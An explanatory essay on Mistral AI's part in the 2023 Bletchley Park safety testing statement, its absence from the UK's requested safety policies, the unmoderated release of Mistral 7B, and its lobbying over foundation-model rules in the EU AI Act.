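# Mistral AI and the Bletchley Park Safety Testing Statement of November 2023

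## What the Bletchley statement says and what it asked of Mistral

The British government published the Bletchley Park safety testing statement on 2 November 2023, the last day of the first international AI Safety Summit. The short document covers the testing of new artificial intelligence models for dangerous capabilities, before and after release, and the part governments should play in that testing. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten industry participants. The industry participants are Mistral AI, which is based in Paris, eight American firms, and Google DeepMind, the London laboratory of another American firm.

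### Mistral and the summit

Mistral was six months old in November 2023. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it on 28 April 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Mistral AI*. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that the company raised $113 million in its first month at a valuation of $260 million. Even in 2024 it had only 65 employees, according to Innovators Under 35's *Arthur Mensch* (2024). Mistral makes foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that others can build applications on. Many of its models are also open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The company released Mistral-7B, an early open-weight model, in September 2023.

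Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *Key Takeaways from the Global AI Safety Summit* (Jones, 2023) reports that over one hundred politicians, executives, academics and campaigners came. Mensch attended as Mistral's chief executive and appears in the group photograph. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of "frontier AI". This was the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models, which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

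The second day had a separate, shorter guest list. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, explained it to MPs six days later, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said the government left China out of the session on testing because Chinese and Western AI companies do not serve each other's markets. It invited the seven American companies that had already given the White House voluntary safety commitments, and added Elon Musk's company and Mistral. Clifford described Mistral as a new French company that had raised a lot of capital and was "crucially" on the open-source side, and so an important voice to include. Seven companies had published their safety policies at the government's request six days before the summit closed, but Mistral was not one of them.

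The government also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test models itself. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting earlier in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A taskforce under the investor Ian Hogarth, which had been hiring researchers for some months, became the Institute, with £100 million for that financial year and the next. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release them.

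### The text

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is subtitled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes". A chair's statement is a summary of a meeting that the chair issues in its own name, and participants do not sign it. Press coverage immediately obscured this distinction. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, referred to the countries as "signatories" of an agreement. The statement was only Britain's account of what the countries and companies had discussed, and there was no agreement for them to sign.

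The main verbs in the statement do not commit the participants to any particular action. In the opening paragraph, the leaders of the listed governments and companies "recognised the importance" of bringing governments together with the developers in their countries to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They then "announced a shared objective" of supporting public trust in AI safety, initially through more emphasis on testing and research, and "acknowledged" a list of further points.

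Two of the acknowledged points concern companies. The first is that new frontier models need rigorous risk assessment before and after deployment, including evaluation for harmful capabilities. The second is that safety is a shared responsibility, but developers have the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" and to find technical means of reducing risks and fixing vulnerabilities. Those who deploy and use the models are responsible for ensuring safe use.

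The Bletchley text gives model developers the job of testing, which is hard to reconcile with what Mensch had been saying. In a talk four weeks before the summit, reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he compared Mistral's models to middleware, "almost as a programming language". People can write malware in a programming language, and nobody holds the language responsible. On his view, safety was a matter for those who build applications on a model. (Sifted's headline calls these people "developers", whereas the Bletchley text uses the word for the companies that make the models, so the disagreement is easy to miss.) Two weeks after the summit, Mensch used the same comparison to argue against the EU's plan to regulate foundation models (Willison, 2023). He could consistently oppose legislation and accept the Bletchley text, since the text does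 not call for any.

Most of the remaining text is about governments and is carefully drafted. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that frontier models undergo external evaluations, meaning evaluations by parties other than the developer. This role covers models "developed within their countries" and is to be performed "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks". Governments may work with other governments "as appropriate". The statement also preserves the right of countries where a model is deployed to protect their own citizens. A footnote defines "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers, which among these participants can only mean the EU.

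Governments also "plan", "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own testing capacity. They "will plan" to share results with other countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so safely. They will plan to develop best practice, exchange staff, collaborate on research and work towards common methods and, "in due course", common standards. The United Kingdom, which "has launched" its Institute, is the only party in the document that has already acted. The companies come closest to a promise at the end, where all participants express a "shared ambition" to work together to put the session's outcomes into practice.

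### Mistral's next model as a test case

If Mistral had set out on 3 November 2023 to do what the statement asked, it would have had under six weeks before it released Mixtral. *Safety in Numbers* (Midha and Mensch, 2023) mentions that the release came in the week of 11 December. Who would have tested Mixtral, under what law, when, and on what material?

The statement's wording on models developed within a country made France, or the EU so far as it had the powers, responsible for seeing to the test, not Britain. The British government might have received the results because people in Britain would use the model, and it kept whatever powers it had to protect its own citizens. Anyone can download an open-weight model anywhere, so every participating government could count as one where the model was deployed. None of this obliged Mistral to send a model to London. CSIS nevertheless reported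 that seven laboratories "based in France, the United Kingdom and the United States" had committed to testing at the British institute, and Mistral is the only company on the list that could be the French one.

It is unclear what France would have used to test the model. The UK government's press release on the summit, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, includes replies from several governments. Singapore named the agency that would work with the British institute and said what the two would do together. France replied that its authorities would take part by "mobilizing the stakeholders and resources already active on AI safety", and gave as examples the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities and Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI. The reply included no mention of Mistral, a new testing body or access to anyone's models. When Britain announced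 its institute in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it had testing partnerships with the United States and Singapore, but none with France.

The statement's only reference to law is the phrase about locally applicable frameworks. Legislators did not reach political agreement until December on the AI Act, the EU law that would later impose duties on the makers of such models. A French official who asked Mistral for Mixtral in November could have cited little beyond the ambition shared at Bletchley Park.

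The statement is just as loose on timing. It calls for tests before and after deployment but sets no notice period, no minimum time for testing and no rule on whether a company must wait for the results. The Institute's first milestone was to have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs on 13 December that the Institute had not evaluated that generation because the models were "not ready to be evaluated yet". Mixtral had come out that same week, so she evidently did not have it in mind.

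She may have been right not to. The statement does not define "next generation", but Clifford had given MPs a rough idea of what the government meant. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. The low end of his range is $600 million, more than five times what Mistral raised in its first month. Clifford also said that the companies able to train at such a scale were all in the United States, London or China, and that some emerging European companies wanted "to have a shot at it". By that description, Mistral took part as a company that might reach the frontier. The statement does not make clear whether it covered any model Mistral was about to release.

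What Mistral would have had to hand over is the hardest point to establish, because the statement does not specify it or use the word "access". In his evidence, Clifford gave the principle that governments should get a model in whatever form the public will get it. If people will use it through a chatbot, testers need only the chatbot. If users can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), testers must be able to do so too. If the model will be open source, "the testing really needs to happen on the full model". Clifford said the government was not at that stage asking companies for their model weights, because the leading laboratories did not give the public the weights either.

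The principle would have required more of Mistral than it did of OpenAI or Anthropic. Mistral would have had to give a government the complete model before release. It would also have had to rely mostly on the test before release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that serves its model through a website can restrict or withdraw it if a later test finds a problem. Clifford attributed this argument to opponents of open release, and named open source first among the issues on which agreement at the summit had been difficult. The statement does not distinguish between open and closed models or set out what should happen if a test goes badly.

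### What the government claimed for it

The British government described the result in stronger terms from the first afternoon. It wrote in the press release that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan", and Sunak spoke of a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

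That last claim fits some of the companies better than others. The access dated from June 2023, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI said they would open their models early to British researchers, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. Mistral had made no such offer. In November Clifford said that officials were still negotiating the detailed access agreements with "those three". Unless Mistral had an undisclosed arrangement, there was no privileged access to its models to deepen.

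The press release includes supporting statements from two company heads, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but none from Mistral. Mistral's absence means little, since seven other participants are also missing and neither Hassabis nor Amodei promised anything specific. Both welcomed the new Institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it. Mistral appears to have made no public comment on the Bletchley statement, then or later.

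Official descriptions grew firmer over the following months. On 8 November Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release, and that "all nine of the companies signed up". The next day the technology department told Parliament that companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next iteration of their models (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In December Donelan said they had "voluntarily signed up" to allow it. By May 2024 Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described an agreement that "developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute" in the committee's press release *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. "Submit" is a much stronger term than "recognised the importance". The UK AI Safety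 Institute described its own mandate more modestly in its *Fourth progress report*, which said that countries and companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".

The number of companies varies by source. The statement has ten names, and Clifford's count of nine treats Google and Google DeepMind as one. Pinsent Masons and other reports also listed nine, but they counted the two Google names separately and left out xAI, Musk's AI company. Mistral is on both lists of nine.

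No one in government claimed that any of this was legally binding. On the day, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* reported that it was "unclear" whether the agreement was voluntary. But when a journalist at Sunak's press conference asked whether a non-binding agreement was enough, Sunak did not dispute the description and answered that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" in the end, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). Clifford told the MPs that the agreement was not a law and that the companies "can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although the government believed they had entered into it in good faith. In September 2026 the committee's present chair, Chi Onwurah, was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were sufficient, according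 to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

### Whether the companies promised anything

A dispute over what the companies had agreed to at Bletchley Park began in April 2024, when Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the Institute a model to test before release. If the companies had promised this access, several of them seemed to be breaking that promise. The *AI Safety Newsletter*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, said that leading laboratories had "committed to sharing their models before deployment" and had failed to do so.

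Critics of this account found no undertaking by any company, in either the published statement or the press release, to give a model to any government. Those who believe in a commitment mostly concede this, but they infer a verbal agreement. Sunak announced in public, with the companies' leaders as his guests, that they would test models together before release, and no company corrected him. When Politico later asked about the missing tests, company representatives said that such testing was difficult or that they preferred to deal with the American institute. None said that their company had never agreed to anything, which would have been the obvious answer if it were true.

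The inference is reasonable, but silence is weak evidence here. A company has little to gain from contradicting a prime minister who has just praised it, and a vague understanding is awkward to deny when it is partly true. Clifford's testimony is better evidence. He helped organise the session, and within a week he told a parliamentary committee, without qualification, that the companies had agreed to testing before release. Yet when an MP asked him whether developers had agreed to provide full access, he referred her to the statement, saying she would see "that they agree to provide access" for tests of extreme risks. The statement contains no such agreement. Either the companies said more at the session than Britain wrote down, or Clifford was reading into the text what he had hoped to get from it. The committee itself, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee,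 seems to have been unsure. Its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), says that refusing access would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley Park, but the accompanying press release omits the word "reported".

The case that Mistral made a verbal promise is weaker than for the other companies. The argument from silence depends on the companies that journalists questioned about missing tests, which were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mistral was also not one of the three laboratories that offered access in June, which gives some independent reason to think those three meant to share their models. The remaining evidence for Mistral is Sunak's general announcement and Clifford's remark that all nine signed up.

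If that remark is accurate, Mistral told the British government in November 2023 that it would work with governments on testing its next-generation models before release. It would have broken its word if it had refused a request to test such a model and then released it, and the committee wanted ministers to name any developer that had done so. To show this, someone would have to establish that the model was of the kind the companies had in mind and that a government had asked to test it. If the published text is all there was, Mistral accepted in general terms that developers should test their models and that governments should see to outside evaluation. It remained free to release a model that no government had examined, and any request to examine one would more naturally have come from Paris or Brussels than from London.

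## The safety policies Britain requested, and why Mistral's is missing

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies, which describe how they managed the risks of their models. The companies published them on 27 October, six days before the Bletchley statement. Mistral submitted nothing, but there is no public evidence that Donelan asked it to, and the known details of the request suggest that she did not.

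### The request and its recipients

The government opened formal talks with "a number of frontier AI organisations" on 4 September, as Donelan told MPs two weeks later in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). One of her five objectives for the summit was to work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer, but her statement does not mention a request for policies. The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, dates the request only to "last month". The government does not seem to have published the letter or a list of the companies that received it, so the recipients have to be inferred from the replies.

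The press release lists six companies that replied: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Independent's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* listed the same six that day. The government page that links to the policies, part of the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), adds a seventh, the American start-up Inflection, as does the summit website in the UK government's *Policy updates* (2023). On 31 October Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, listed the same seven in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. A footnote there calls Inflection "a late addition to the list", which is probably why the press release omits it.

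Soares describes the seven as the companies the government asked, not just the ones that answered. He may have had no better source than the website. The government's phrase, "several leading AI companies", does not rule out an eighth that was asked and never replied.

Donelan's later evidence makes it less likely that an eighth company was asked for its policy and did not respond. In December she told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, "I asked the companies to publish their own safety policies. They did that." She added that nobody had seen all the safety policies of "the top frontier companies" before. If Mistral had ignored her request, it would have been careless to tell a committee examining her record on AI that the companies had complied.

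### The nine areas and how the companies scored

Donelan's request covered nine areas:

- Responsible capability scaling: the company decides in advance which risks it will watch for as its models improve, and at what point it would slow down or pause.
- Model evaluations and red teaming: the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and has people attack them to find weaknesses.
- Model reporting and information sharing: the company tells governments and users enough about its models for them to judge whether and how to use them.
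- Security controls: the company protects its systems against theft, especially the model weights (the trained parameters).
- Reporting structure for vulnerabilities: outsiders have a way to tell the company about flaws they find.
- Identifiers of AI-generated material: the company helps people tell whether AI made or altered a piece of content.
- Research on the risks of AI: the company studies the dangers that frontier models pose and how to deal with them.
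- Preventing and monitoring misuse: the company watches for people who use its models to do harm, and tries to stop them.
- Data input controls and audits: the company checks its training data and removes material likely to make a model more dangerous.

On the same day, the government published a companion paper with 42 best practices under these headings, which it described as a point of reference that companies did not have to follow. Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 academics, regulation experts and technical researchers, scored six companies' policies against it in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They gave two points for each practice a policy met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure, then converted the total, out of a possible 84, to a percentage. At least two people independently assigned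 and checked each score. The review does not cover Inflection.

| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data: it seems to have taken the question to be about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling: policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling: it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling: policy not yet published |
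| Amazon | 58% | Model reporting: no mention of model cards, no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Security of weights, and monitoring of misuse |

Only Anthropic had already published a policy on capability scaling. None of the six met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people seriously misused it. All six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely.

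The scores measure how well a document matches a list, so a company could do well by writing a thorough one. Matthew Gray, who read the policies more closely than Soares and contributed to the MIRI article, complained that there was little in them to evaluate unless a company argued with the questions or gave an obviously bad answer. For example, he could not say whether it mattered that one company offered up to $15,000 to people who found bugs and another up to $20,000. Soares would have failed all six because he thought the companies' whole course was too dangerous, whatever they wrote about it. The policies still put each company's account of itself on the public record, where reviewers could find the gaps, but Mistral had no such document.

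### Possible reasons for Mistral's absence

No official has explained why Mistral is missing, but the most likely reason is that the government requested policies from the companies that had given the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023. Those companies were already the core of the guest list for the session on testing, and Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials called them "the White House seven". Without the two additions, Mistral and xAI, the participants in the Bletchley statement are the same seven companies that published policies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.

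Microsoft wrote in its policy that many of the nine areas "relate to the voluntary commitments we published in July", and marked the connections section by section. Meta (2023) quoted the White House commitments under several of the headings. Unlike Mistral, both companies had already made such commitments, and they must have seen the British request as a check on their progress.

This explanation also accounts for xAI, which has no policy on the government's list either. A reason specific to Mistral, such as a French company's reluctance to report to London, would not explain xAI's absence.

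Mistral may also have been left out partly because it was so new. It released its first model on 27 September, so unless Donelan wrote in the last days of the month, she chose the recipients before Mistral had a product. This is a weaker reason, since a safety policy can cover models that a company is still building, and capability scaling is entirely about future models. A month also passed between the release and the publication date, and Inflection's late arrival suggests that companies could still be added.

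Or the government may not have considered Mistral a frontier company. Its press release said that some of the practices, including capability scaling, "are not designed for lower capability or non-frontier AI systems", and it aimed the companion paper at leading organisations at the frontier. Mistral AI described its first model as "only a first step toward building the frontier models on our roadmap", so by its own account it had not yet built one. The government still invited Mistral to a session on testing frontier models, but Clifford's stated reason was that Mistral spoke for open source, and a company can have useful views on that subject before it has a frontier model.

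### The release of Mistral 7B

If Donelan had asked, Mistral would have had one model to write about, Mistral 7B. It released the model by posting a link on Twitter with no explanation. The link led to a torrent, a file that users copy from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to take down. The licence lets people use the model for any purpose. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admired both the model and how it was released. In his newsletter, *Import AI 342*, Clark (2023) called it "Libertarian Cyberpunk with French characteristics".

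The release post, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), compares the model with Meta's Llama 2 family on reasoning, general knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics and code. It reports no safety tests. Mistral also released a version it had trained further for chat, which the post calls "a quick demonstration" without "any moderation mechanism". The company says it looks forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails.

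404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported, based on archived copies, that Mistral added that passage to its original post after Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, began posting the model's answers. Röttger compiled 178 questions and answers. The model explained how to kill one's wife and described the benefits of ethnic cleansing, but when asked how to beat one's wife, it refused and recommended a therapist. Sifted reported that it also gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to provide.

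Röttger objected more to Mistral's silence about the answers than to the answers themselves. He told 404 Media that the company had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to release them. He said that if it meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. He thought a well-funded company had a responsibility to be open about this, especially because it was presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, "where safety was a key design principle".

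Mensch answered the critics in early October, in the talk at Sifted's conference where he compared his models to a programming language. "It was not a mistake," he said. He thought the best way to make AI safe was to build a model that can answer anything and then tell it what not to answer, and he left the second step to application makers. But he accepted that companies like his had a duty to give developers the tools to put guardrails on a model.

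Mensch's argument has some merit. A homework helper for children and a tool for police analysts need different limits, and the maker of the underlying model cannot know which one developers will build. Refusals are also a weak safeguard in an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. But Mensch's reply does not address Röttger's complaint. Developers who have to add safeguards need to know how the model behaves without them, and Mistral was in the best position to find out and tell them. As for the tools, Mistral said in the release post only that it hoped to work on some.

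### What Mistral could have reported

Meta is the fairest comparison, because Llama 2 was also open-weight and Meta also had to explain how a company manages the risks of a model it has given away. In its section on evaluations and red teaming, Meta reported that employees, contractors and outside firms had attacked Llama 2 across a wide range of risks, from criminal planning to bad medical advice. It had also tested whether the model could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings "marginal". It had submitted the model to a public hacking event in Las Vegas where over 2,500 people tried to break several companies' systems. The only results Mistral could have taken from its release post for this section were capability scores. Mistral could also have added any unpublished tests and any work on guardrails it had done since September.

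Mistral could easily have met the request on reporting vulnerabilities. Meta listed four channels for Llama 2, covering technical problems, risky outputs, security bugs and breaches of its usage rules. Mistral's post names no channel for reporting dangerous answers. Röttger posted his examples on Twitter, and Mistral changed its page afterwards.

The government conceded in its companion paper, in a passage that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote, that open-weight developers see less of what people do with their models and cannot use many of the usual methods of preventing misuse. It suggested that they could at least try to enforce their licences. Meta's licence listed prohibited uses, but Mistral had chosen one that prohibits none. Even with its licence, Meta came last of the six, and its whole entry on monitoring misuse after release reads "See response above". Judged on the release post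 alone, Mistral would probably have come below Meta.

A policy from Mistral could still have been worth reading. Mistral could have said what it would test for before it released the frontier models on its roadmap. Five of the six companies in the review had not yet answered that question in a published policy either. Mistral could also have repeated the case for openness it was already making on its website, where it argued that open models let public institutions and private companies audit them for flaws. The government accepted part of that case in the companion paper, writing that open access to "low-risk models" may improve understanding of AI safety through public scrutiny. Clifford told MPs that the risk from the models of the day was "relatively low". Mistral 7B may well have been low-risk, since it was a small model and much of the information it gave about bombs and poisons was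 already on the internet. To show this in a safety policy, Mistral would have needed to publish the kind of tests Röttger had asked for.

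## Mistral's campaign against AI Act rules for foundation models

For five weeks after the Bletchley summit, the EU argued over whether its AI Act should cover foundation models. Mistral, which had just joined a discussion of how to test such models, wanted the Act to regulate only what people build with them.

### The rules under negotiation

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have regulated AI by use, banning a few uses, setting strict rules for risky ones and leaving most of the rest alone. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 exposed a difficulty with this plan, because one model can serve thousands of uses, some harmless and some risky. The European Parliament responded in June 2023 by proposing duties for the companies that make the models. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, sets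 out the main ones. Under a new Article 28b, developers would have had to show the authorities the "reasonably foreseeable risks" of a foundation model to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have had to disclose that AI had produced the content and publish a summary of their copyrighted training material.

Parliament then had to settle a common text with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In October the negotiators turned to a tiered approach, with light duties for most foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. They seemed to have agreed on it on 24 October. The researcher Jascha Bareis writes in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the stricter duties included red-teaming before deployment and outside audits afterwards. Corporate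 Europe Observatory cites an estimate that about ten developers would fall into the top tier, and the five it names are all American.

Nine days later, the Bletchley participants acknowledged that frontier models need assessment before and after deployment. EU negotiators were close to making similar assessments compulsory.

France, Germany and Italy, all listed in the Bletchley statement, objected on 9 November, a week after the summit. Parliament's negotiators walked out the next day and the talks broke down. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", and they wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act. Developers would publish technical sheets on their models, covering intended uses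 and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Sanctions would follow only after repeated breaches.

Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quotes a Parliament official as saying, "This is a declaration of war." Axel Voss, a German member, was more measured. He replied that even self-regulation would need minimum standards on transparency, cybersecurity and information, and that Parliament was asking for exactly that, Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*.

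### Cédric O and the open letter

Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022 and a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron, led Mistral's lobbying. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the introduction to his sworn evidence before a French parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations.

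In June, O and two others had started an open letter against Parliament's text, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). About 150 people signed it, most of them executives of large European companies. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) named Mensch, Lample and Lacroix among the less well-known signatories. The signatories complained that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases", and that the cost would drive companies and investors out of Europe.

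They still supported some safety rules, writing that a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before new models come out were "requirements that must be enforced". They thought fixing the details in legislation was bureaucratic and ineffective, so they wanted the law to state broad principles and a body of experts to apply them.

Mistral had remarkable access to officials for a company with 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded, and that Macron invited it and other start-ups to dinner at the Elysée Palace. O and Mensch both sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI. The group also says that France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government, though it cites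 no finding that he broke the ban. PYMNTS reports that in December 2023 the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral in parliament of trying to weaken the Act.

O told the inquiry in 2026 that his views had not changed at all since he was a minister. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him as saying in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. His 2026 claim is consistent with that quote if he meant regulation of how AI is used. He told the inquiry that he supports strict rules for AI products aimed at children, which is the business he is now in. But he also said that the provisions he objected to were added to the text in September 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the letter he had started in June, in which he criticized rules for foundation models that Parliament had already adopted.

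Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported that Mistral was "leading the charge" against rules for foundation models. Mistral denied that it had lobbied to block regulation. The denial is defensible if "regulation" means the AI Act as a whole, since neither Mensch nor O opposed rules for applications. It is weak as a denial about rules for the models themselves, because Mensch argued publicly against those in November and O recalled under oath that Mistral had made its "scepticism" about them known.

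It is less clear how much Mistral changed the governments' minds. Corporate Europe Observatory believes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, "tipped the scales". Its most striking evidence is a tweet by Stanislas Polu, who runs another French start-up and was also invited to dine with Macron. Polu wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce it the next, but the group does not say what the announcement was. Germany had its own company to protect in Aleph Alpha, which had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Microsoft had already made the same argument in March, when it told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Mistral probably mattered mainly because it was a French company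 that stood to lose from the rules, which gave Paris a reason to adopt an argument that American firms were already making.

### Models or applications

Mensch set out his case on 16 November, two days before the joint paper, in a post that Willison reproduced. He argued that a foundation model is an engine that does nothing until someone uses it, and that the law already deals with such general tools. He again compared models to programming languages, arguing that governments respond to malware written in C by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating C. Language models, he continued, are another, more abstract way of programming a computer, and "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". He concluded that lawmakers should regulate how models are used.

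Mensch argued, according to a summary of a podcast interview on Tubegraph, that regulators should press application makers to show that their products work safely. These companies would then demand better models, putting "second order pressure" on developers like Mistral. This was his answer to the objection that companies building applications did not make the model and cannot fix it.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, disputed nearly every step. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) argued that developers already treat models as products, since companies such as OpenAI charge for access to them. It also argued that choices about data and design limit what anyone can achieve later. An application maker can reduce factual errors but cannot stop biases in the training data from carrying through into its product. If a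 widely used model has a flaw, thousands of products inherit it, and their makers know less about its cause than the developer does. The law professor Philipp Hacker, who had signed the June letter, argued in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that the law should put the duty on the developer, because it is cheaper to fix an error once in the model than a thousand times in the applications.

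Mensch's mechanism should work for faults that customers notice. A bank that is held responsible for its chatbot's mistakes will look for a more accurate model. But it has little reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a poison, the kind of risk the Bletchley session was about. With an open-weight model there may also be no application maker to press, since the people who got dangerous answers from Mistral 7B needed only the model.

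The comparison with C has a similar weakness. A programming language contains no instructions for building a bomb, whereas a model may have learned some and can explain them to someone who could not have worked them out. When O spoke to the inquiry, he used a hammer as his example instead, saying that the law does not regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy leading the questions, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She was thinking of social media recommendation algorithms, but her reply applies at least as well to a model that composes its own answers.

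### The December deal and the compute threshold

The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December. It kept rules for the models, which the final text calls "general-purpose AI models", but most face only transparency duties and some copyright provisions. Stricter duties, including testing, apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computation. Lawmakers used the amount of computation as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be.

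Hacker thought that only GPT-4, and perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two other models, exceeded the 10^25 threshold. Open-source models below it were largely exempt. He called the minimum standards "a tiger too toothless" and cited Mixtral, which Mistral released two days after the deal, to argue that the threshold was flawed because developers were learning to get more out of smaller models, so a capable model could stay well below it. He wanted basic safety duties for every foundation model, and cited a study that estimated compliance would cost about 1% of development costs even for models below the top tier.

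O objects to the threshold for nearly the opposite reason. He told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that it makes no sense to regulate a model based on its power when people may use it to study clouds, develop medicines or suggest cat videos. He would accept heavy duties for companies that work in a risky field or have very many users. He said the threshold was a problem for small new companies, but not for one as well funded as Mistral. This point is weak, because a start-up that can afford to train a model above the threshold can probably afford to test it. O's better point is that training powerful models may become cheap enough for small companies to cross the threshold.

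The Act does regulate models, which Mensch had argued against, but Mistral avoided most of the burden. "In its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us," Mensch told *Le Monde*, in an interview that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes. This contrasts with the warnings of that year, when O wrote that the provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. The final rules were much lighter than Parliament's, so both men may have been right about the version each was describing. But Mistral never showed that the October version, with its strict duties for about ten developers, would have stopped it from building anything.

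### The Microsoft investment

In late February 2024 Microsoft announced that it had invested €15 million in Mistral and would offer Mistral's models on its cloud platform. The Star's *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024) reported that Microsoft first said it had taken no stake, then explained that the money would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. Several members of the European Parliament were furious because they had softened rules to protect a European challenger that now had an American partner.

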